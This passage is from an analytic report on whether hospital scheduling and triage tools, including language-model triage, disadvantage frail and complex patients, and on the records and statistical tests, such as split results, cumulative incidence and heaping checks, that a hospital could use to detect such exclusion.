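Nguyen's results show that figures on under-triage can easily mislead. Among patients who died or soon needed intensive care, nurses had given one of the three less urgent levels to a slightly smaller share of those aged 80 or over (11.1%) than of those aged 18 to 64 (14.0%). But a far larger share of the older patients were critically ill, so there were 1.42 such misses per 100 visits by older patients, compared with 0.55 per 100 by younger ones.

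The same urgency level also carried different risks at different ages. At level 3, which includes most patients, those aged 80 or over were 3.5 times as likely to die or need early intensive care as younger adults. A tool that sorts patients by level and then by arrival time ignores this difference. One that also uses age can at least partly correct for it, as long as its label records real illness. The study covers one American hospital, where nurses also overestimated urgency, placing about half of the older patients who did not have a critical outcome in the two most urgent levels.

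Frailty poses a different problem, because a frail patient may need a lot of work without being in immediate danger. *Acute medical care resource utilization of frail older patients* found that such patients had more tests, longer stays and more admissions, although triage staff did not generally see them as acutely ill. An accurate urgency score would rightly put many of them behind sicker patients. But a percentage target also gives a hospital the least reason to treat these patients next, and an urgency score does not correct for that. *Comparing Older Adults Assigned a Low Acuity Triage Score*, a study from the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, concluded that emergency departments should prepare to assess older people more fully even when their scores are low, and that people aged 85 and over seemed to be at the highest risk of under-triage.

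A good tool could find some of the patients a busy nurse misses. At a university hospital in Kraków, Poland, staff under-triaged 34.4% of severely injured patients aged 65 or over, according to *Undertriage of geriatric trauma patients in the emergency department*. Many of those with head and neck injuries were fully alert when they arrived, which may have hidden how badly hurt they were.

*Redefining Trauma Triage for Elderly Adults* used machine learning on 274,347 ambulance cases in Seoul to design new triage rules for older patients. The existing guidelines identified 54.1% of those who went on to need intensive care, and the new ones identified 72.8%. For patients who died in hospital, the figure rose from 59.9% to 81.5%. The researchers tuned the rules with a statistic called F2, which penalises missed patients more heavily than F1 does, so part of the improvement may have come from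 accepting more false alarms. That trade-off may be worthwhile for frail patients, provided the hospital has the staff to respond.

This study and the one by Brown and colleagues both tested predictions on past records, so they can show which patients a tool would have flagged, but not whether anyone would have waited less.

### Language models and details in the notes

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can triage from ordinary text instead of fixed inputs. That could help complex patients, because a nurse's note may mention confusion or a blood thinner when the form has no box for it. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) also found that language models handled missing data better than conventional machine learning did.

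But researchers have repeatedly found that some details in the text affect the assessed urgency when they should not. They usually write one case, change a single fact about the patient and see whether the advice changes. The largest such test, by Omar and colleagues, gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often when the patient was Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and advanced scans more often when the patient had a high income.

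*From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025), an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' work, reports the size of the effect on the five-level urgency scale. With a plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini rated Native Hawaiian women as considerably more urgent than white men on the same clinical facts, with average levels of 2.38 and 3.05. Asking the models to reason step by step consistently reduced the bias, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed little to begin with. Developers have since replaced these models, so a hospital has to test the version it will use.

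*Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) compared positive and negative statements of the same background fact. Merely mentioning the subject often changed the severity score, regardless of what the statement meant in context. If living arrangements had this effect, "lives alone" and "does not live alone" could move the 84-year-old's score in the same direction.

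In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's health assistant, which the public already uses, on 60 written cases in 16 versions each. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies, the assistant advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. That figure has been widely repeated, but it is based on only two conditions, and 28 of the 33 errors concerned one patient with worsening asthma. In an extra test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the assistant made no such errors in 128 responses.

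The tool's advice also depended on what family or friends said. In borderline cases, a remark from them playing down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Just over half of the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within what doctors considered acceptable. The risk is still worth checking for patients who rely on someone else to describe their symptoms, as many confused older people do. Race and sex had no significant effect, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one.

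Other tools did better in similar tests. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) found that a product made for doctors tended towards caution. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. Of 50 high-risk cases, 4 were under-triaged by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 by Grok 4.1. Error rates could therefore differ widely between the products a hospital is considering.

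These experiments mostly varied details such as race, sex and income, which should not change the urgency score. Frailty needs a different standard, because the 84-year-old will often deserve a higher urgency than a fit person of 50 with the same symptoms. A tool that gives them identical scores may be underestimating her urgency. An auditor can add dementia, a blood thinner or a second serious illness to a set of written cases, ask experienced clinicians how each addition should change the urgency, and compare their answers with the tool's.

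### General practice

Evidence is thinner for tools that sort requests to GPs. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to evaluate such tools in the NHS. They describe the existing evidence from primary care as limited and raise concerns about patients with disabilities, little English or unreliable internet access. They expect to finish by the end of January 2027.

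Most of the published figures come from organisations with an interest in the results. NHS England says a pilot of AI triage through the NHS App at a practice in Sussex cut the number of patients waiting on the phone by 29%. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported that NHS England had not published further details, such as how many patients used the tool. Shorter phone queues could help people who can't use the app, if they still get through to someone who can book them an appointment.

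Healthcare Management's *AI smart triage GP booking system integrated with the NHS App* reports that the average wait for an appointment fell from 11 days to three with Rapid Health's Smart Triage, and that 70% of patients were seen within a week. If both figures describe the same patients, the other 30% waited more than seven days, and the 70% must have waited little more than a day on average. Some of the 30% may have chosen a later date or needed a particular doctor. They may also include many people with several illnesses, whose problems don't fit a quick appointment. Rapid Health could show whether they do by publishing waits by age and number of long-term conditions.

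### Referrals in North West London

Hospitals also triage the referrals that GPs send them, and a mistake at this stage can keep a patient off the waiting list. NHS England's Demand Centre, a tool for this triage, runs on the Federated Data Platform. It went live in North West London in March 2026 and had supported the triage of 26,544 referrals by the end of that month, according to the leaked memo that Digital Health News saw. Staff had uploaded more than 6,900 of these, about a quarter, by hand.

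The number measures only how fast the tool spread. NHS England does not appear to have published how many of the referrals hospitals accepted, redirected or sent back to the GP, or how old and ill the patients in each group were. It has not explained publicly how the tool sorts referrals either, so it is unclear whether software proposes a decision or only sets out the information for a clinician. The uploaded referrals should be checked separately, because software may get less usable information from a scanned letter than from a completed form.

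In January 2026, a British Medical Association representative had already asked whether a related tool, the platform's software for checking waiting lists, was reading GPs' letters and, in effect, making clinical decisions. The minutes of NHS England's *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group* (2026) record the answer that the software looks for certain terms or documents and prompts a person to review the record. Human review is a safeguard, but the choice of terms still affects whose records a person reviews, and the answer did not cover the Demand Centre.

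To find out whether the Demand Centre steers complex patients such as Mr K away from the list, someone would have to compare the referrals that hospitals returned in March with accepted ones for the same condition, and check what has happened to those patients since.

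## Recording the data that a monitor needs

A monitor is a regular check on whether complex patients fare worse than others after a hospital adopts a scheduler or triage tool. It cannot detect that people were excluded if nobody kept records of them. Hospital systems exist mainly to manage patients who are still waiting, so the hospital may have to start keeping some of these records just for the monitor, well before the tool goes live.

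### Counting everyone

The monitor's denominator should include everyone who is referred to the service or arrives at it, whatever happens to them next. Suppose GPs refer 100 complex patients and 100 others to a clinic. The clinic returns or removes 40 of the complex patients and 4 of the others without treating them. Of the rest, 45 complex patients and 72 others start treatment within 18 weeks. The share starting on time is 75% in both groups if the monitor counts only patients who stayed on the list, but 45% for complex patients and 72% for the others if it counts everyone referred.

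The choice of denominator affects how to interpret a reassuring finding about English waiting lists. Prendergast, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *The elective care waiting list*, found that median waits were 23 to 35 days shorter for people aged 85 and over than for those aged 18 to 24, depending on the area. Frail patients and those with long-term conditions also tended to have shorter waits. The researchers thought hospitals were giving priority to people with greater needs. That may be right, but they measured all completed pathways, including those that ended without treatment. In the one area with usable data on why pathways ended, only 47% ended in treatment and 30% ended in a decision not to treat. Some of the short waits could therefore come from surgeons promptly turning down frail patients.

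For planned care, the hospital should keep every referral and every GP's request for advice, including those it sends back before the waiting-time clock starts. It should also keep the records of patients whom a surgical hub refuses, another hospital takes over or a clerk removes from the waiting list. For emergency care, the hospital should count patients from when they arrive, including those whom staff redirect to an urgent treatment centre or a same-day unit.

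Ireland's National Treatment Purchase Fund, or NTPF (2026), requires hospitals to keep each patient in the data they submit until four weeks after the patient's admission or removal, even if someone added the patient by mistake. A monitor should also ensure that no patient simply disappears from the data, but it would need to keep these records for years.

The hospital also needs a dated log of changes in what it counts. NHS England (2026) notes that since February 2024 hospitals should no longer include community service pathways in their 18-week figures. A trust that compared 2023 with 2025 could mistake the effect of this change for a change in its patients. The regional or national figures that a hospital uses for comparison can also omit whole trusts. Sheffield Teaching Hospitals and Torbay and South Devon submitted no data for May 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS referral to treatment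 (RTT) waiting times data May 2026* (2026).

### Fixing complexity at referral

The hospital should record how complex each patient is before the tool acts on them, using data that neither the tool nor its users can change. If the hospital waits until surgery is near, the patients it treats will have fuller records than those it passes over. *Comparison of the predictive ability of clinical frailty scale* notes that patients having planned surgery have historically had more of their other illnesses recorded than emergency patients, because they often had a preoperative work-up. On a waiting list, the same effect could make the treated patients look sicker than those passed over, even if the hospital were choosing the fittest.

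Since July 2025, hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria have had to record a patient's ASA grade, the anaesthetists' score from 1 to 5, when the patient joins the surgical list. Under the *Elective Surgery Information System (ESIS) manual 2026-27* (2026) from Victoria's Department of Health, staff may complete the grade once they have the patient's health information, but must not update it if the patient's health later changes. They enter 9 if nobody has documented a grade. A monitor should report these patients separately, since they may include many of the most complicated ones.

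If the hospital fixed the complexity value at referral, it would class Mr K as fit, because the clinic discovered his angina only after he had joined the list. The hospital should therefore record a second value when the surgeon decides to operate, and keep the first. The referral value can show whether the hospital turns complex patients back, and the later value can show whether it books them more slowly.

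### Choosing a measure

No single measure captures everything that makes a patient slow or difficult to treat.

| Measure | What it records | Main weakness for a monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Charlson index | Weighted points for serious diseases such as heart failure and cancer | Ignores frailty; Mr K's angina alone scores nothing |
| Hospital Frailty Risk Score | Weighted points for 109 diagnosis codes in hospital records | Misses frail people who have not been in hospital recently |
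| ASA grade | A clinician's judgement of general health | Clinicians can disagree, and may not grade a patient until surgery is near |
| Expected theatre minutes | Predicted length of the operation | Changes whenever someone updates the prediction model |
| Number of long-term conditions | A count, usually from the GP's record | Mild asthma counts as much as severe heart failure |
| Need for an interpreter or carer | Extra time or help at appointments | A blank can mean "no" or "nobody asked" |

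The Hospital Frailty Risk Score was designed for people aged 75 and over. *The use of linked routine data to optimise calculation* explains that the score draws on the current admission and on emergency admissions in the previous two years, but that researchers have been inconsistent about using the earlier admissions. The current admission has not been coded when the patient arrives, so a monitor should leave it out, as *Association between hospital frailty risk score, risk of sepsis and adverse outcomes* did. Illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed add nothing to the score. If the 84-year-old who fell has not been in hospital for two years, she will score zero, the same as the 25-year-old with the swollen wrist.

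GP records can fill some of that gap. The electronic Frailty Index is the fraction of 36 problems, including symptoms, disabilities and abnormal test results, that are found in a patient's GP record. Someone with nine of them scores 0.25, which counts as moderate frailty, according to *Frailty assessed by administrative tools and mortality in patients with pneumonia*. The hospital has to obtain the index from outside, so its booking staff can't alter it.

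Expected theatre minutes are closest to what a scheduler selects on. But if the scheduler supplies them, a software update can change which patients count as complex. For the monitor, the hospital should calculate them from a table of past operation times or with a fixed version of the model, and keep using that version even after the scheduler switches to a newer one.

The waiting list also shows whether someone is waiting for more than one specialty, which is another clue. In West Yorkshire, Prendergast and colleagues found that 54% to 62% of waits that overlapped in this way ended within 18 weeks, compared with 74% to 80% of other waits. Part of this gap may arise only because people who wait longer have more time to join a second list. Counting only the other pathways already open at referral would avoid this problem, but it would miss Mr K's heart condition.

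A sensible minimum set of data for planned surgery is age, expected theatre minutes and a measure from GP records. These come from different sources, so a single change in recording is unlikely to distort all three.

### Coding drift

Coding drift, a change over time in how fully staff record patients' illnesses, can hide selection. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 patients a hospital treats are complex, and its records identify 60% of them, or 180. The hospital then adopts a scheduler, and the number of complex patients falls to 240 per 1,000. In the same month, a new on-screen prompt reminds staff to enter other illnesses, and the share identified rises to 75%. The records again identify 180 complex patients per 1,000, so the monitor shows no change.

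Drift can also look like selection. If the hospital still treated 300 complex patients but a clumsy new record system cut the share identified to 45%, the count would fall to 135, and the hospital would appear to have stopped treating 45 complex patients.

Better recording of complexity can also lower the average wait for both complex and other patients without changing anyone's wait. Suppose three patients recorded as complex wait 20, 22 and 24 weeks, and three others wait 10, 12 and 17. The averages are 22 and 13 weeks. If better recording moves the 17-week patient into the complex group, the averages fall to 20.75 and 11 weeks.

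No study appears to have measured drift at a hospital that was adopting a scheduler, but records seem to depend on more than patients' health. *External Validation of the Hospital Frailty-Risk Score in Predicting Clinical Outcomes*, an Australian study of heart failure, warns that hospitals may under-record frailty because they concentrate on acute illnesses that bring in more money. A change in payment rules could therefore change how frail patients appear in the records. Studies of surgical patients also disagree on whether adding the frailty score to the Charlson index improves predictions of outcomes, and *Beyond the revised cardiac risk index* attributes the disagreement to variations in coding.

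The simplest warning sign is a jump in the average number of diagnoses recorded per patient when the tool is introduced. If this happens, the hospital should distrust any change in complexity that appears at the same time. A better check is to have a clinician grade patients' complexity from a random sample of referral letters from before and after the tool started, without knowing which period each letter came from or what happened to the patient. If the clinician's grades stay level while the coded scores rise, coding practice has probably changed.

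### Coding why patients leave

England's status codes merge some reasons that a monitor needs to distinguish. The table lists each reason worth recording, with the nearest code in NHS England's guidance.

| Reason to record | Nearest English code |
| --- | --- |
| Treatment started | 30 |
| Active monitoring, at the patient's request | 31 |
| Active monitoring, at the clinician's suggestion | 32 |
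| Missed first appointment | 33 |
| Treatment no longer needed | 34 |
| Patient too ill for the treatment | 34 |
| Patient declined treatment | 35 |
| Patient died before treatment | 36 |
| Transferred to another hospital | 21 (clock keeps running) |
| Referral refused or returned to the GP for advice | None of its own |
| No reply to messages | None of its own |
| Duplicate or error | None of its own |

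Code 34 is the most troublesome because it covers someone whose test results were normal, someone who has joined a transplant list and, presumably, Mr K if his surgeon decides his heart is too weak for the operation. Code 32 can also mislead, because it includes patients who turned down two reasonable offers of a date.

Victoria has more codes, including separate ones for patients the hospital could not contact and patients treated elsewhere. But its Department of Health tells hospitals to use "surgery declined or not required" when a patient's health has permanently worsened and surgery is no longer possible. Patients who became too ill for surgery while waiting therefore get the same code as those who changed their minds, although a monitor of complex patients needs to tell the two groups apart.

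For each exit, the record should give the date and the role of the person who decided it. If the patient goes to another hospital, the record should keep the original pathway number and clock start so that the monitor can follow the patient. It should also show any new referral for the same problem within a year, because such referrals would suggest that some removals were mistakes.

### Keeping the tool's own records

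To see whom a scheduler passes over, the hospital has to save everything the program considered each time it ran. Mr K's entry for one session might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Session | Tuesday morning, hip surgery, 240 minutes |
| Candidates | 42 patients, including Mr K |
| Ready for surgery | Yes, for the past seven weeks |
| Predicted length | 130 minutes, model version 4 |
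| Score and rank | 0.61, 19th of 42 |
| Constraints failed | None |
| Tool's recommendation | Three other patients |
| Staff override | None |
| Times passed over so far | 6 |

The log should also record the objective and its weights, because the same score can mean something different after a supplier changes them. For each override, it should give the reason and name both the patient who lost the place and the one who gained it. For a triage tool, the log should record the inputs, score, cut-off, suggested route and the route the patient actually took.

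"Passed over" needs a strict definition. One workable rule is to count a patient as passed over each time they were ready, the session suited their operation, and the hospital booked someone else who was no more urgent and had joined the list later. The monitor should count these cases from the saved lists, not take the number from a counter inside the tool.

For patients who are not always ready for surgery, the monitor should record both the total wait and the number of days they were ready. Victoria has a code for patients whose surgery must wait until their health improves, and its official waiting time includes only the days on which a patient was ready. This is fair to hospitals, but it could hide months of waiting for a heart test that the hospital was slow to arrange.

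Nobody should be able to edit these records without the change being recorded. Victoria's system records the date on which staff enter a patient and does not let them change it later, and the department keeps a register of its manual corrections. Hospitals there may not alter their data between extracting and submitting it. An English hospital could include similar conditions in its contract with the supplier, and the right to keep the logs if it changes product.

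### How long a baseline to keep

The hospital should have about two years of records from before the tool starts, because waiting lists change with the seasons. Gooroo estimates that England's list typically shrinks by around 42,000 pathways in December. Targets that fall due in March also distort the data at the end of the financial year, as the spike in unreported removals in March 2026 shows.

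The hospital also needs time for follow-up. It needs 70 weeks of data to follow a full year's referrals for 18 weeks each, or two years of data to follow each patient for a year. Follow-up has to finish before the tool starts, or the tool will affect some of the baseline patients. A small specialty may need longer. If it treats 300 patients a year and a fifth are complex, a year of data will include only 60 complex patients.

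This need not delay the tool by two years, because most of the records already exist. The hospital can calculate the Charlson index or count long-term conditions for past patients, but it can't recover an ASA grade that nobody recorded.

A provider cannot recover logs from before it had the tool, but it can run the tool in the background for about three months, saving each draft while staff book patients as usual without seeing it. This would also show whether the tool would have passed over complex patients more often than the clerks did.

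### What England's figures contain

Neither of England's two main sources on planned-care waits is enough for a monitor. The monthly official statistics come from totals that hospitals submit. The Waiting List Minimum Data Set, which hospitals and private providers of NHS care submit every week, has a record for each pathway.

| Information needed | Monthly statistics | Weekly data set |
| --- | --- | --- |
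| Length of wait, by specialty | Yes | Yes |
| Individual pathways | No | Yes |
| Intended procedure | No | Yes, but often blank |
| Exit reason | Only whether treatment involved admission | Yes, but often blank |
| Illness, frailty or expected theatre time | No | Not in the extract that researchers have used |
| Referrals returned before the clock starts | No | No |
| Times passed over | No | No |

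Missing exit reasons are a serious problem. Prendergast and colleagues found no exit reason for about half of the waits in West Yorkshire. In North West London, the reason for almost 40% of waits was either unknown or in an unspecified non-treatment category. NHS England's monthly checks would not reveal selection either. They look for problems such as missing data and sudden changes in volume, so a hospital that treated 50 simple patients in place of 50 complex ones could pass them all.

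The published weekly data set is less detailed than the records behind it. NHS England's *Waiting List Minimum Data Set (WLMDS) Information* describes breakdowns by age, sex, ethnicity and deprivation for each hospital and, separately, for each specialty across England, so readers cannot use these files to compare older and younger patients waiting for the same specialty at the same hospital.

Researchers can add the missing health information by linking records. The Bennett Institute's *Who is waiting and for how long* (2026) reports that its secure platform, OpenSAFELY, has used patients' NHS numbers to link part of the weekly data set to GP records, hospital records and deaths. The institute used the linked data to study opioid prescriptions among people waiting for orthopaedic procedures. According to OpenSAFELY's *tpp schema*, the completed pathways in the extract ended between May 2021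 and May 2022, so the extract is too old to monitor a current tool. But the linkage shows that a national monitor is technically possible. Local links may be harder, since Prendergast and colleagues could match only a small proportion of pathways to hospital records.

A hospital should also save its own copy of any published figures it relies on. NHS England's *Statistical publications consultation* (2026) says the organisation publishes more than 200 sets of reports and plans to reduce the number.

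### Who should hold the monitor

The team rewarded for the headline measure should not be the only one to read the monitor. Senior managers should not be the only readers either, because Tenbensel and colleagues traced much of the gaming in New Zealand to them. The supplier would also be a poor choice as sole reader, because it has a product to sell.

An analyst who reports to the hospital's quality and safety committee would be better placed to run the monitor, with a doctor who treats frail patients helping to interpret the results. Someone outside the hospital should receive the analyst's report at the same time as the committee. NHS England's *National elective access policy* already requires both the hospital and the board of the local health system to sign off the rules for managing waiting lists, and they could include the monitor in those rules. But both may be under pressure over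 the 18-week standard, so a patients' representative or an auditor with no stake in the target should also see the results.

NHS England's national group on its data software includes some of these people, among them representatives of patients' organisations, the Royal College of Surgeons and the Information Commissioner's Office. The minutes of its January 2026 meeting (NHS England, 2026) record sensible questions. For instance, the surgeons' representative asked about prioritising patients on waiting lists and pointed out that hospitals have little information about some of those patients. But the minutes mention no results from individual hospitals, and a local monitor would need outside readers who see the actual figures.

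The booking team should still get every report, because it may know that a surgeon was ill or a scanner broke down. The team should not be able to edit the logs, change who counts as complex or choose which months each report covers.

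## Testing for exclusion, with a worked example

Once a hospital has these records, an analyst can run seven tests for exclusion, roughly in order of effort. Each can miss cases that another would catch.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Results split by complexity | Complex patients doing worse while the headline rises | Patients missing from the denominator | Common on real waiting lists, but not around a new tool |
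| Cumulative incidence | Removal in place of treatment | The reason for the removal | Real surgical lists, split by urgency |
| Heaping at the limit | A rush to beat the limit for one group only | Exclusion long before the limit | Has found gaming, but not exclusion |
| Times passed over | Patients who lose their turn | Patients never marked as ready | Has found skipped patients on transplant lists |
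| Comparison with other services | A change specific to the service with the tool | Selection that every service practises | Has found a shift in case mix between hospitals |
| Control chart | A change soon after it begins | Changes in very small groups | Simulations of clinical models |
| Clinical review | Removed patients who still need care | Patients who never reached the list | A similar inspection found hidden waits in Phoenix |

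No published study appears to have used any of these tests to detect a scheduler or triage tool excluding complex patients. They are all reasonable proposals for that purpose, though some have worked on related problems.

### Results split by complexity

Suppose a service receives 1,000 referrals in the year before it adopts a scheduler and 1,000 in the year after. Each year, 800 of the patients are simple and 200 are complex. The table shows how many start treatment within 18 weeks.

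| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 480 of 800 (60%) | 576 of 800 (72%) | +12 points |
| Complex | 110 of 200 (55%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | −15 points |
| All | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 656 of 1,000 (65.6%) | +6.6 points |

The overall figure rises because the hospital treats 96 more simple patients in time and only 30 fewer complex ones. To judge whether the fall among complex patients could be chance, the analyst can use a z-test for two proportions:

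z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of complex patients treated in time before and after, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of complex patients, and p is the share for both years together.

- p = (110 + 80) ÷ 400 = 0.475
- Bottom line = √[0.475 × 0.525 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 0.050
- z = (0.55 − 0.40) ÷ 0.050 = 3.0

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as an alarm, because chance alone would produce a difference that large only 5% of the time. For a z of 3.0, the figure is about 0.3%.

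Now suppose the hospital removes 30 of the untreated complex patients from its list, and the analyst leaves them out of the denominator.

- Share treated in time = 80 ÷ 170 = 47%
- p = (110 + 80) ÷ 370 = 0.514
- Bottom line = √[0.514 × 0.486 × (1/200 + 1/170)] = 0.052
- z = (0.55 − 0.47) ÷ 0.052 = 1.5

The alarm has disappeared, although no additional patients have been treated. The overall figure has improved again, to 656 out of 970, or 67.6%. Removing 22 patients would have been enough to bring z below 1.96.

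A test of the gap between the two groups is harder to defeat by removing patients. Simple patients gained 12 points and complex patients lost 15, so the gap moved by 27 points. Dividing this by the square root of the sum of p(1 − p)/n over all four groups gives a z of 4.9. With the 30 patients missing, z is still 3.5. About 60 patients would have to be removed before this test missed the change. But the gap can also widen when simple patients gain and complex patients do not change, which may be unfair but is not exclusion.

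The share of patients treated within a time limit does not show how long the others waited. *Topic 5*, a study of waiting lists in North West London by Yarwood, Lee-Crossett and colleagues (2025), found that demographic groups differed more in median wait than in the share of pathways completed within 18 weeks. *The Implementation Cost of Fairness in Service Policy Selection* (2026), which tests fast-track rules in a simulated emergency department, compares groups by average wait, by the wait that 90% of patients do not exceed, and by the average of the longest 10% of waits. The last two measures are useful for complex patients, whose waits may be much longer than the limit.

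When a patient gives up waiting, that simulation records their wait as the time until they left. An analyst who copied this rule could be misled, because a frail patient who left untreated after an hour would lower the group's average wait.

### Cumulative incidence of treatment

The cumulative incidence of treatment is the share of all referred patients who have started treatment by a given week. Removal is a competing event, meaning one that happens instead of treatment. The formula adds up the following for every week so far:

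(share of patients still waiting at the start of the week) × (patients treated that week ÷ patients still waiting at its start)

Suppose the 200 complex patients in the second year leave the list as follows, with six-week periods in place of single weeks.

| Weeks since referral | Waiting at start | Treated | Removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–6 | 200 | 20 | 10 |
| 7–12 | 170 | 30 | 10 |
| 13–18 | 130 | 30 | 10 |

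The three periods add 10%, 15% and 15%, so the cumulative incidence of treatment is 40%, the same as in the full count.

The more familiar Kaplan-Meier method gives a higher figure if the analyst treats removed patients as censored. The calculation then stops following them and assumes they would have had the same chance of treatment as those who stayed. The result is 1 − (180/200 × 140/170 × 100/130), or 43%, which is three percentage points more than the share of patients who actually had an operation.

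*Time on wait lists for coronary bypass surgery in British Columbia, Canada* used the Kaplan-Meier method in this way. That is reasonable for measuring how fast surgeons treat the patients who remain, but not for finding exclusion. Using cumulative incidence does not by itself solve the problem. *The risk of death associated with delayed coronary artery bypass surgery* calculated the cumulative incidence of surgery and of death, but censored patients who left for other reasons. An analyst looking for exclusion should count every kind of removal as a competing event, and record referrals the hospital turned back as removals in week zero.

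If every patient has had 18 weeks of follow-up, a simple count also gives 40%, but cumulative incidence can also include recent referrals and show when the groups diverge. The analyst can also draw a curve for removals, which in this example reaches 15% by week 18. Gray's test, a standard test, can show whether the curves for simple and complex patients differ by more than chance.

Sobolev, Fradet and colleagues (2013), in *The occurrence of adverse events in relation to time after registration*, applied these methods to 12,030 people waiting for heart bypass surgery in British Columbia. Semi-urgent and non-urgent patients died at similar weekly rates, 0.5 and 0.6 per 1,000. Comparing these rates alone would have missed that, because non-urgent patients waited longer, their odds of dying on the list were nearly twice as high after adjustment.

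The study compared levels of urgency, but its adjusted figures also give some information on complexity. In any given week, patients aged 80 or over had 16% lower odds of planned surgery than those in their fifties. However, patients with no other illness also had lower odds than those with less serious chronic conditions, so surgeons were not simply choosing the healthiest. Another 3.2% of patients had emergency surgery before their planned operation. An analyst should count these operations separately, because emergency surgery after a long wait is not a success for the booking system.

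### Heaping at the limit

A threshold effect shows that staff respond to the waiting-time limit. Testing for it separately among simple and complex patients can show whether staff respond for both groups.

Tenbensel and colleagues measured the heap before New Zealand's six-hour limit with a simple formula:

Spike = a − (b + c) ÷ 2

Here a is the percentage of admitted patients who left in the last 15 minutes before the limit, b the percentage in the 15 minutes before that, and c the percentage in the 15 minutes after the limit. If these are 9%, 4% and 2%, the spike is 6 points. By 2012 it was over 8 points at one of the four hospitals Tenbensel and colleagues studied and about 4 at the others. They also checked what percentage of stays recorded as 360 to 369 minutes were recorded as exactly 360. About 10% should be, but at one hospital the figure reached 24%.

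For the four-hour standard, the analyst would use the intervals ending at 225, 240 and 255 minutes. A spike only among simple patients suggests that staff rush to meet the limit for them but let complex patients exceed it. If the spike is only among complex patients, staff may be moving them to another unit just before the limit.

*Performing or not performing* shows that similar headline figures can conceal large differences between A&E departments. In 2014–15, 4.7% of patients at one English department and 4.5% at another breached the four-hour limit, but 20.8% of patients at the first left in the last 20 minutes before the limit, compared with 8.6% at the second. Across England in 2013–14, admitted patients had a distinct peak at four hours, while discharged patients had a much flatter pattern. Admission is a rough substitute for complexity, so this comparison is close to the split test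 proposed here. It found different pressures on the two groups but did not find exclusion.

A density test is the more formal method. *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators* (2018) describes the version that Quinn and colleagues applied to hospitals' percentages. It fits a curve to the data on each side of the limit and compares their heights where they meet:

T = (height just above − height just below) ÷ standard error of the difference

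The analyst can apply the test to individual waits, separately for simple and complex patients. If waits are recorded in whole weeks, the analyst needs a version that allows for the gaps between whole numbers. *Party Bias in Union Representation Elections* (Frandsen, 2017) develops one for vote counts.

If the test finds no significant jump, there may still be one. Fitzgerald (2024) ran 45 tests on data from 36 publications and found that over 44% of them could not rule out a jump of 50% at the threshold. This matters most for complex patients, since they are usually the smaller group. Quinn and colleagues could not report results for some specialties because they had too few observations.

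A scheduler can also exclude patients without producing a heap in the waiting times, because well before the limit it can already be too late to finish a long case on time.

### Times passed over

For this test, the analyst uses the scheduler's saved lists to see who was available for each session and who got a place. Suppose a session has n ready patients of equal urgency, m of whom are complex, and the hospital books k patients. If complexity played no part, the expected number of complex patients booked would be:

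E = k × m/n

The variance of that number is:

V = k × (m/n) × (1 − m/n) × (n − k)/(n − 1)

The analyst adds up the expected numbers, variances and actual bookings over all sessions, then calculates z = (actual − expected) ÷ √(total variance). With 20 ready patients, 5 of them complex, and 3 places in each session, 40 sessions should include 30 complex patients. If the hospital books only 15, z is −3.3.

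That figure exaggerates the certainty, because the same patients appear on the list week after week. The analyst should repeat the calculation on random samples of patients, not of sessions, to see how much the result varies. The analyst could also compare the bookings with those that date order would have produced. If complex patients have been waiting longest, date order would have booked more than 30 of them.

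The best published example is kidney transplantation in the United States. An algorithm ranks the patients for each kidney from a deceased donor, and the organisation that supplies the kidney is supposed to offer it in that order. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) found in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort* that 22.6% of these transplants in 2024 were out of sequence. The practice had grown while regulators were pressing the organisations over how many of their organs were used.

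The study examined 4,313 donors who had one kidney allocated in sequence and the other out of sequence. Since both kidneys came from the same person, the donor's health was unlikely to explain who got which. Among patients already on dialysis, those who received the out-of-sequence kidney had typically spent 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for the others. Recipients of the out-of-sequence kidney were also more likely to have private insurance, but they were slightly older and more often diabetic, so this was not simply a preference for healthier patients.

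A transplant centre can have a clinical reason for passing over the patient at the top of its list. *Characterization of Transplant Center Decisions to Allocate Kidneys to Candidates* found that 3,169 of 4,668 kidneys went to someone other than the centre's top-ranked patient. These kidneys tended to be of lower quality, so some may not have suited that patient.

Some health services already measure how often they treat patients in turn. Clinical Excellence Queensland, part of the Australian state's health department, recommends treating 60% to 80% of patients in each urgency category in waiting-time order, leaving the rest for flexibility. A hospital could meet this target and still exclude every complex patient. If a category has 80 simple and 20 complex patients, the hospital can reach 65% by treating 65 of the simple patients in turn and none of the complex ones. The indicator would be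 much more useful if hospitals reported it separately for complex patients.

### Comparison with similar services

The share of complex patients treated in time may fall for reasons unrelated to the tool, such as a shortage of anaesthetists across the region. A difference-in-differences calculation allows for this:

Effect = (after − before, with the tool) − (after − before, without it)

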